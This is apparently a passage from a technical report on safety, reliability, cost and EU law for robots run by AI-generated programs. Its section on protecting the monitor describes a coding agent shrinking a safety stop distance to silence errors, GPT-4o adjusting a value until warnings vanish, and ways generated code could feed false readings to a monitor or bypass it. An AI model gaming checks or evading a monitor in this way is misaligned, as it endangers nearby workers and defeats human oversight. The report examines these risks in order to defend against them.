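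The three theorems leave most of the physical questions open. If an engineer set the stop distance to 1 centimeter, the monitor would still satisfy them and let the arm hit people. The proofs also assume the readings are correct, and they don't establish that a decision arrives in time or that the robot carries it out. Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations, with no live sensors or physical robot.

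The monitor also evaluates each moment separately. If a program doesn't slow down when ordered to, the monitor repeats the order instead of stopping the robot, unless another reading changes. When a person moves back outside the stop distance, the three theorems don't rule out an immediate restart.

### When stopping causes harm

Cutting the power is a safe way to stop most factory arms because the brakes hold the arm still, but a walking humanoid robot falls over when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap", because machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. A humanoid has to stay powered and keep balancing, even if the order to stop arrives while one foot is in the air.

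In a test cell measuring 3 by 1.5 meters, a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up and puts down small cubes. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side. If anyone breaks a beam, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless order to stand still, and the robot can't resume until the operator resets the system. Engineers can use established methods to calculate the reliability of the equipment that detects the person and issues the order. They can't yet do this for the robot's response, which depends on its balancing software and an ordinary onboard computer.

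Robots that don't need to balance can also do harm by stopping. A gripper that loses power may drop a pan of hot oil. An arm that freezes after trapping someone's hand keeps pressing on it, when it should back away.

Moving to a supposedly safer place can be even worse. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misjudged its situation, tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, and dragged a pedestrian across the street.

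The right response therefore depends on what the robot is doing, and someone has to choose it before the robot starts. A robot carrying bread can stop and hold on, but one carrying a pan of hot oil may have to find the nearest clear surface and lower the pan onto it. Finding that surface makes the trusted controller more complicated and harder to verify, so it may be wiser not to give such a robot hot oil.

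### Keeping generated code away from the monitor

None of these protections works if the generated program can change them. A coding agent that is trying to get rid of an error may find that the quickest fix is to reduce the stop distance from 0.89 meters to 0.1. It doesn't need any bad intention to do this. GPT-4o adjusted one number until the warnings went away in Kim and colleagues' experiments, and a threshold is just another number. A program could also interfere with a monitor by:

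- sending it false distance readings
- restarting it or using up the computer time it needs
- sending commands straight to the motors
- changing the declared weight of the gripper's load, which some arms use to tell contact with a person from the pull of the load

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes using language models to draft safety rules and predict trouble, but argues that "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal". The proposed monitor discards any prediction it can't verify and falls back on its ordinary checks, so a language model can make it more cautious or quicker to act but can't switch it off.

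The safest arrangement is to run the monitor on a separate computer with its own sensors and send every motor command through it. If two protections share a computer, one crash can disable both. Ding and colleagues' humanoid also has a laser-based obstacle stop, but they leave it out of their safety argument because they haven't established that it works independently of the robot's other software.

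The safety settings also need protection. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires checksums for them and measures against unauthorized changes. Generated code should count as unauthorized by default, even when the agent that wrote it has permission to edit the rest of the program.

A program may need different limits, for example when the robot is carrying a bread knife. The monitor can accept a program's request for a lower speed or a larger separation distance and reject any request to loosen a limit. A person would have to approve a higher speed separately, after someone had recalculated the separation distance.

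## Reliability and cost in repeated work

A monitor can keep a robot from hitting anyone, but a company that runs the same program thousands of times also needs it to finish the job. A success rate that looks excellent in a demonstration can be far too low for repeated use.

### Seven cables in a row

GaP's trials with USB-C cables show how quickly small error rates add up. A UR5 arm had to plug a cable into each of seven sockets in a row, unplugging it before moving to the next. The program finds each socket partly by touch, making contact and then trying positions within a one-centimeter square. It counts the cable as inserted once it is more than 6 millimeters deep at a force of 30 newtons. Chen and colleagues ran the whole row five times in each direction.

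| Order | Successful insertions | Complete runs | Where the failures fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 32 of 35 | 2 of 5 | One in each of three runs |
| Descending | 32 of 35 | 4 of 5 | All three in one run |

The arm succeeded at 91% of insertions in both directions. If every insertion had the same chance of success and none affected the others, the chance of completing all seven would be

(32/35)⁷ ≈ 0.53

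or between two and three complete runs out of five. The real results differ from this only because of where the failures fell. Three failures in five runs can spoil three runs at most and one at least, and the two directions happened to produce both extremes.

Failures often cluster because they share a cause. If three failures were distributed at random among 35 insertions, all three would fall in the same run only about 3% of the time. Something may therefore have been wrong throughout the descending run with all three failures, such as a shadow across the sockets, although one run is weak evidence.

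Clustered failures leave a technician with fewer incomplete runs to deal with. At this failure rate, 100 runs would contain about 60 failed insertions. These would leave 60 runs incomplete if they were spread out as in the ascending runs, but only 20 if they came in groups of three. A rule that stops the robot after two failures in a row would cut most of those 20 runs short.

Longer jobs also require a higher success rate per insertion. If errors are independent, a robot can fail at only about 1 insertion in 700 to complete 99% of seven-socket runs. A robot that succeeds at 99% of insertions has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

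### What a perfect record can show

GaP fetched the right grocery item in all 25 of its trials on a real arm. To see what this says about the failure rate, suppose the true rate is *f*. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works well once *n* is above about 20.

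| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 25 grocery trials were split evenly among five arrangements, one of which had a tall basket. All five trials with the tall basket succeeded, but five trials are too few to rule out a program that fails nearly half the time in that arrangement.

Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. GaP needed an average of 67 seconds to pick up and place an item on the real arm, so 3,000 trials would take 56 hours of continuous work. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

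The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble the robot's future work. A hundred trials on one afternoon, under the same lights and with the same few items, may say little about how the robot will perform the next morning. If failures cluster by day, testing on ten different days is more informative than running ten times as many trials on a single day.

### A generated graph against an expert's

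Chen and colleagues compared GaP's program for washing crates with a graph that an expert had built by hand. In simulation, two arms grip a crate by narrow slits in its sides, lift it off a stack, turn it over and place it on the table of a washing machine. The crate's starting position varied by up to 2.5 centimeters and 15 degrees.

| | GaP | Expert's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 150 trials | 143 (95%) | 148 (99%) |
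| Average time per trial | 179 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Successes in a three-hour run | 55 of 59 | 58 of 59 |
| Successes per hour | 18.3 | 19.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GaP's reliability and throughput approach those of the hand-tuned program. The successes support this, but the failures differ more. GaP's program failed 7 times in the 150 trials and 4 times in the three-hour run, compared with 2 failures and 1 failure for the hand-tuned program. If a person needed ten minutes to clear up after each failure, the three-hour run would take 40 minutes of that person's time with GaP's program and 10 with the hand-tuned one. The difference in the 150 trials could still be due to chance, and it would take several hundred more trials to find out.

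Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GaP's reliability isn't yet at industrial levels. They give the industrial standard for speed as 500 units an hour, or about 7 seconds each. The real grocery robot took 67 seconds per item, or about 54 items an hour. They propose to speed it up by making fewer calls to vision-language models and spending less time planning motions.

The crate task was slower still, but the expert's graph was nearly as slow, so the model's authorship can't explain much of the extra time. Turning over a crate with two arms also takes much longer than dropping a parcel into a sack, and few robots would do it in 7 seconds.

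### Updates to parcel-sorting robots

According to a report by Ambi Robotics, which Lorica summarizes, agents analyzed 500 events from the company's parcel sorters in commercial service and developed three candidate fixes in about ten hours. The company then tested all three for ten days on working robots in customers' warehouses. Two reduced throughput. The third increased it by 4.2 packages an hour, and the company rolled it out to part of its US fleet.

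张 attributes the figure of 15,000 extra packages per robot per year to testing, but it must be a projection, since the test lasted ten days. At 4.2 extra packages an hour, a robot would have to sort for about 3,600 hours a year, or nearly ten hours every day, to reach that figure. That is plausible in a busy warehouse, but a robot that works one shift on weekdays would gain closer to 9,000.

The gain is also small compared with the robots' existing throughput. Ambi Robotics previously reported that its robots made 500 sorts an hour with 99.6% accuracy. If the updated robots work at a similar speed, 4.2 more packages an hour is an improvement of less than 1%. Detecting a change that small requires a careful comparison, because daily variation in the mix of parcels can easily affect throughput by more than that.

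Choosing the best of three fixes also makes the result look better. If none of them had an effect, each would be about as likely to look helpful as harmful, and at least one would look helpful seven times out of eight. Lorica's summary omits the margin of error and the number of test robots, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 4.2 is luck. The summary also covers only throughput. At 500 sorts an hour, 99.6% accuracy means two wrong sorts an hour, and a fix that sped up the arm but caused one more wrong sort an hour could cost the customer more than it saved.

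The two failed fixes may be the more useful finding, because anyone who had installed all three without the warehouse test would have slowed the robots down with two of them. Ten hours of agent work followed by ten days of testing is still a fast way to find an improvement, but testing takes most of the time.

Simulated gains can be much larger. *Late Autumn* (2026) describes agents that raised simulated throughput by 22% to 60% by adapting a general planner for teams of robots to one warehouse. The agents optimized throughput alone, so some of the gain may have come with longer delays, higher energy use or more wear on the robots, none of which the experiment measured. The changes have not yet run on physical robots, though people can review each one before they do.

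### Letting the model act directly

Everything so far assumes that a program written in advance is worth having. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that it often isn't, because its author has to foresee every surprise and write a rule for it. After a failed insertion, for example, the robot might need a closer look, a new estimate of the alignment or a different angle of approach. Their system, AGP, leaves that choice to the model while the robot works:

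1. One agent turns the instructions into a task definition with a goal, constraints and criteria for completion.
2. A second agent reads it, requests camera images and works out what to do next.
3. It writes and runs a short program, perhaps to locate a part and move the gripper there.
4. It looks at the result, then revises its estimates or its code.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reports that the task is done.

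Jia and colleagues tested AGP on real robot arms with GPT-6 Astra as the agent. They also built an accelerated version, which submits several actions at once and returns to the model early only if a measurement or movement goes wrong. Times and costs are averages over successful trials.

| Task | AGP | Time and model cost | Accelerated | Time and model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | 8 of 10 | 37 min, $16.62 | 5 of 5 | 8 min, $3.82 |
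| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 22 min, $11.69 | 5 of 5 | 10 min, $4.19 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 min, $21.07 | 5 of 5 | 17 min, $7.52 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 min, $8.24 | 4 of 5 | 4 min, $1.69 |
| Fold a towel, one end at a time | 5 of 5 | 51 min, $24.14 | – | – |

These tasks are difficult for a robot with no training on them. They were also slow because the arm spent most of its time waiting. In one 49-minute assembly run, the model's planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the robot's movements took 24%.

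Jia and colleagues then prepared programs for three of the tasks with GaP and a similar system, ASPIRE. All three methods used GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | GaP, simulated | GaP, real | ASPIRE, simulated | ASPIRE, real | AGP, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble two pairs | 8 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Assemble four pairs | 1 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Build a pyramid | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

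A perfect record in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. ASPIRE's pyramid program succeeded in all 25 simulated runs, which is enough to rule out a failure rate much above 11% in the simulator. Yet it failed 9 times out of 10 on the real arm, even after ASPIRE had refined it there.

GaP's result is harder to interpret because its graphs mostly failed in simulation too. Jia and colleagues blame unreachable arm positions, failures to recognize objects, and graphs that included few ways to recover. They had moved GaP to a six-joint arm, which has fewer ways to reach awkward spots than the seven-joint arm used for GaP's grocery tasks. They also chose difficult tasks because ordinary picking and placing posed little challenge for AGP. Chen and colleagues had designed GaP for ordinary picking and placing with known objects, so each team tested its system on work that suited it.

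Other trials also favor direct control. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests by the AI data company Toloka on a two-armed robot, with 20 fixed scenes per test. GPT-6 Astra first wrote a conventional program that detects objects, builds a 3D scene and plans the arm's path. This took one engineer a couple of evenings. Toropov would once have expected it to take several engineers months.

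| Method | One object, one container | Three objects, two containers |
|---|---|---|
| Program that Astra wrote in advance | 60% | 30% |
| Astra choosing from ready-made motions described in text | 25% | – |
| Astra controlling the arms from camera images | – | 90% |

The gap between 30% and 90% is too large to be chance. The program was good at identifying the right object but failed almost every time on unusual shapes such as clamps, which nobody had planned for. A repair loop might have fixed some of those failures. Two evenings of work is also very little for a program meant to run for years. Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026) reports that a newer system, AMP1, which also has a model control the arm directly, succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across twelve tasks. That is about nine trials per task, so even a task with no failures could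 have a true failure rate of 28%.

### Paying once or paying every time

Toropov puts the cost of direct control at about $5 an episode. That is cheap for a one-off job, but the cost recurs each time the job is repeated. With a prepared program, most of the cost comes at the start. For assembling two pairs of parts, ASPIRE's preparation took about an hour and cost $18.90. Each successful run then took 2.9 minutes with no charge for the coding model, while AGP took 9.2 minutes and cost $4.47. If both always succeeded, ASPIRE would be cheaper overall from the fifth run and faster overall from the tenth, including preparation. For the pyramid, where preparation cost $78.13, it would be cheaper from the seventh run and faster from the twenty-second.

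Neither always succeeded. ASPIRE's pyramid program would need about ten attempts for each pyramid, and someone would have to clear away the fallen blocks after every failure. Reusing a program is valuable only once it works, and none of the prepared programs in that comparison worked well enough.

GaP's grocery program cost about a cent to write and runs without an agent. On a comparable job, packing four objects into a box, Jia and colleagues found that AGP took 413 seconds and cost $2.49. At that rate, packing 500 objects would take over 14 hours and cost about $310, while a robot working at the industrial standard would finish in an hour.

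These costs will probably fall. Jia and colleagues also packed the box with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that they ran on their own computers. It succeeded in all five trials with no charge per use, but took 582 seconds. The choice of model also affects reliability. On the two-pair assembly with high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all five trials, and Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in three. Of two smaller GPT-5.6 models, one succeeded once and the other failed every trial.

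The loss of a readable program is harder to fix with a cheaper model. A person could approve AGP's task definition, which states the goal and constraints, before the robot moves. The model writes the rest during the task, and its code may differ depending on the starting positions. The code and the model's notes can help someone find out afterwards why a tower fell. Any protection put in place beforehand has to come from limits outside the agent, such as the bounds that AGP's separate controller places on the arm's workspace and motion.

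A company can combine methods. Suppose a prepared program packs 97% of items correctly and passes the other 3% to a model that acts directly, with Toloka's figures of $5 per item and a 90% success rate. Averaged over all items, the model then costs 15 cents per item, and failures fall from 30 per thousand to 3. This assumes that the program detects every failure, which many generated programs don't, and that the items it can't handle are no harder than average for the model.

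The person who approved the program would not have approved those rescues. But AGP can already save what worked, including grasp settings and short programs, for later runs. On the pyramid, four rounds of saved experience cut the average time by 18% and token use by 31%. An engineer could test a saved rescue and add it to the program as a new branch for a person to approve. The robot could then handle the next clamp without extra time or tokens, and a reviewer could see in advance how it would pick the clamp up.

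## Safety standards, law and responsibility

An engineer who adds a recovery routine to a packing program may make the arm move in a way that nobody considered when the company judged the robot safe. The industrial rules for judging safety include ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218. These rules cover an arm that packs loaves into crates in a bakery, but not a similar robot that handles bread in a home.

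### How an industrial robot becomes acceptable

ISO 10218 treats an arm on its own as an incomplete machine, since the danger depends on what the arm holds and who works beside it. The integrator, the company that combines the arm with a gripper, a conveyor and other equipment, therefore assesses the whole installation. ISO 12100, which ISO's *Safety of machinery* describes as a method for designing safe machines, supplies the steps:

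1. Define the machine's limits, including its purpose, its range of movement and the ways people might foreseeably misuse it.
2. Identify the hazards, such as a crate trapping a hand against the conveyor.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability.
4. Reduce any risk that is too high. A safer design comes first, then protection such as a light curtain, and warnings come last.
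5. Repeat until the remaining risks are acceptable.

Protection that depends on a control system is a safety function, and it needs a stated reliability. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives some of the default levels in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218:

| Safety function | Result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions stop | PL c or SIL 1 |
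| Protective stop | The hazardous functions that a protective device controls stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |

PL stands for performance level, from ISO 13849-1, and SIL for safety integrity level, from IEC 61508 and related standards. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that works 4,000 hours a year, that is less than one in 250 years. Showing this by observing the robot would take about 3 million working hours without a failure, or 750 years at that rate, so engineers instead calculate it from component failure rates, duplicate circuits and automatic self-tests.

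Programming mistakes don't have a failure rate in this sense, since a faulty line of code is faulty from the first day. The standards therefore deal with software in other ways:

| Standard | What it asks of software |
|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Designers consider software errors when they look for hazards |
| ISO 10218 | The software in each safety function meets that function's level, and designers consider cyberattacks |
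| ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 | Developers of safety software write a specification, review and test the code against it, control who can change it, and analyze the effects of every change |

These levels apply to the software that protects people, not to the program that packs the loaves. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports that two drafts of a new edition failed and that a third appeared in August 2026. The third draft would also cover hazards from remote software updates and from AI that develops unintended behavior.

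Before the robot starts work, engineers run acceptance tests at the integrator's workshop and again in the bakery. They might break the light curtain's beam and measure how long the arm takes to stop. Armenta argues in *AI-Generated Code* that the same tests apply whether a person or a model wrote the program, and that the engineer remains responsible. This works for a program that stays the same, but if an agent rewrites the program after testing, the earlier tests may not cover the robot's new movements.

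How much a new program matters depends on what the risk assessment assumed. It changes little if the integrator assumed that the arm could make any movement its safety functions permit, with any object in the bakery. But if the assessment relied on the arm always approaching the conveyor from the left, a harmless-looking edit can invalidate the assessment.

### Task code and safety code

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Code that uses a camera image to detect whether someone is too close, and stops the arm if so, is a safety function, while code that decides which loaf to pack next is ordinary task code.

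If a model writes code that gets the packing order wrong, the robot might crush a loaf, but a separate certified monitor still stops the arm when someone approaches. A model can also write the monitor, but a mistake there removes this protection. A developer who uses a generated monitor has to meet its required reliability and follow the development process for safety software, which a coding agent's usual cycle of editing and retrying doesn't satisfy. Keeping generated code out of the safety functions avoids most of this work.

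Some code is hard to classify. A routine that closes the gripper on a loaf is task code, because a falling loaf hurts nobody. But if the same routine holds a 15-kilogram crate above a bench where people work, a dropped crate could seriously injure someone. The integrator then needs either a gripper that keeps its grip without the program or a much more careful assessment of the routine.

### The Machinery Regulation

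The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It makes manufacturers responsible for showing that a machine meets its safety requirements. Several of these matter for generated code:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. This includes task code, although a working monitor can prevent the hazard.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where the change could create a hazard. An agent that reduces a stop distance to clear an error would break this requirement.
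- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a form they can understand. A reviewable plan is an obvious way to do this.

The law is strictest for self-evolving parts that protect people. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess the conformity of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such systems when they form part of a machine.

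It isn't clear which generated code this covers. A monitor that an agent keeps revising from the robot's experience probably evolves, but one that a model wrote once, and that engineers then froze and tested, doesn't in any ordinary sense. The European Commission is preparing a guide, but its editors had not agreed the text on AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until they do, freezing the code is the safer choice legally as well as technically.

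Standards are also late. Authorities presume that a machine meets a legal requirement if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has listed for that requirement. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gained this status on 7 September 2026, but under the old Directive, which expires four months later. The Italian technical publisher Certifico notes that the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 doesn't have this status under the new Regulation and doesn't cover all its requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against the current state of science and technology in the meantime.

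### When an agent rewrites the program overnight

The Regulation treats some changes to a machine as substantial modifications. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It comes after the machine has gone on sale or into service. It can be physical or digital.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
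4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the bakery connects a coding agent to a robot whose manufacturer never planned for one. Each night the agent rewrites the packing program to save time.

| What the new program does | What would make the robot safe again | Substantial modification? |
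|---|---|---|
| Packs the loaves in a different order, within the assessed speed, load and space | Nothing | No |
| Swings crates over a walkway the arm never reached before | A light curtain connected to the safety controller | Probably |
| Lifts full crates instead of loaves, so that the stand could tip over | A heavier base | Probably |
| Picks up a bread knife | A plain fence, with no change to the safety controller | Probably not |

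Oddly, the change in the last row may not count as substantial under the test because the remedy is simple, even though a robot waving a knife is clearly more dangerous than one holding a loaf. The bakery would still have to protect its workers.

Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. An AI agent can't legally be that person, so the duties would most likely fall on the bakery. Private individuals who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt.

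If the manufacturer had sold the robot with the agent and planned for nightly changes, condition 2 would not be met, and even the walkway program might not count as a substantial modification. But the Regulation requires the original risk assessment to cover hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. Whether the manufacturer or the owner is responsible for the same program can therefore depend on whether the manufacturer planned for such changes.

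Companies have little official help in applying the test. A supplier of machine-building components, item, recommends a German labor ministry paper written for the old Directive. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), an industry guideline, stresses risk assessment and thorough documentation.

Operators are unlikely to repeat a full assessment every day. It is more practical to assess a range of permitted programs once, with limits on speed, load, workspace, objects and tools. Software can then release new versions that stay within that range and hold the rest for a person to review. Certified safety functions can enforce the limits on speed and workspace, but a rule such as "no knives" usually depends on a less reliable camera-based check.

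### The AI Act and the US position

The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and until July 2026 these were due to apply directly to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly, and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation.

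| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in its Annex III, such as some biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

A robot sold in February 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behavior, but possibly not the additional AI requirements. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* warns manufacturers not to read the amendment as a general delay, because the January date hasn't changed.

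The amendment also redefined "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Under its introductory text, AI used only for purposes such as automation or performance optimization does not serve a safety function. A coding agent that speeds up packing seems to fit this exclusion. However, the definition itself also covers any component whose failure endangers people. An integrator who wants to keep the agent out of the high-risk category therefore has good reason to show that the robot stays safe even when the generated program is wrong.

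The United States has no equivalent system of conformity declarations for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specific to these robots and relies on general workplace rules, including an employer's duty to remove recognized serious hazards. Industry follows a national version of ISO 10218, and AI CERTs reports that the trade association A3 has adopted the new edition as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The standard is voluntary, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue after an accident that it had taken reasonable care.

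### Who answers for one injury

Suppose the bakery's robot arm works without a fence and has a certified contact force limit of 100 newtons. The approved plan includes the step "Push the full crate onto the conveyor." The original program pushed the crate flat side first. One night, the agent finds that turning the crate saves two seconds, so it changes the program to push the crate with a metal corner first. The next morning, a worker reaches in to straighten a loaf, and the corner traps their hand against the conveyor.

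The plan hasn't changed, and the force limit works as certified. But a force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² over 10 square centimeters of flat plastic and 200 N/cm² over half a square centimeter of metal. ISO 10218 limits pressure as well as force for this reason. The integrator had measured the pressure only for the flat side.

Several people or companies contributed to the injury:

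- **The model supplier** provided the model that wrote the change. Its responsibility is probably limited if it sold a general-purpose model and the bakery chose to connect it to a robot. The case would be stronger if the supplier had advertised the model for unsupervised robot control.
- **The skill author** wrote "push". If the documentation required a flat leading side, the agent misused the skill. If the skill accepted any orientation without a warning, its author left out an important limit.
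- **The integrator** assessed the cell. If it supplied the agent as part of the cell, it should have considered that the agent might turn the crates, and it bears the most responsibility.
- **The person who approved the plan** saw a step that described both programs equally well. Blaming them would be unfair unless someone had shown them the turned crate and they had accepted it.
- **The employer** decided who worked near the arm and how. If it connected the agent itself, without new tests, the main responsibility moves from the integrator to the employer.

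This is a judgment about who could have prevented the injury. Who pays compensation depends on contracts, insurance and national law. A separate EU law, Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product and lets injured people claim against manufacturers without proving negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Armenta's rule makes the engineer responsible, but it doesn't settle this case because no engineer read the new program. A company can avoid this uncertainty by naming a person who must release each version or who is responsible for the automatic release rule.

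### Records that would settle it

Each of the doubtful points in the bakery case has a record that could resolve it, if someone kept it.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The risk assessment and its assumptions | Whether the integrator planned for an agent or for turned crates |
| The plan version and approval, with the approver's name, the time and what the screen showed | Whether anyone accepted the turned crate |
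| Every version of the task code and skills, with the model's version and instructions | Which program was running, and where the change came from |
| Test results for each version | Whether anyone had measured the pressure from the corner |
| The safety settings and a log of changes to them | Whether the force limit was really 100 newtons |
| The robot's positions, forces and stops | What the arm did |

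An approval needs to include the digest of the code it covers, or nobody can prove that the robot ran the version the approver reviewed.

The Machinery Regulation requires some of these records. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least 10 years, and authorities can request source code if they need it to check compliance. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must stay available for five years. For self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems, data on safety decisions must stay available for one year. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes a draft standard, prEN 50742, that covers how to design such logs.

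These rules could still miss the most important record in the bakery, the version of the program that turned the crate. The five-year log covers versions of safety software, but that program was task code. The Regulation also requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their installed software in general, but that passage sets no retention period and doesn't explicitly require a copy of each old version. The two logs exist only to show authorities that the machine complies, so an injured worker may need another legal route to see them.

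If the agent overwrites its program every night, the version that caused the injury could be gone by the next morning. Keeping every version would take little storage, about 365 megabytes for ten years of programs at 100 kilobytes a night. Camera recordings need far more space and raise privacy concerns, so the bakery might keep only the minutes around each stop or collision.
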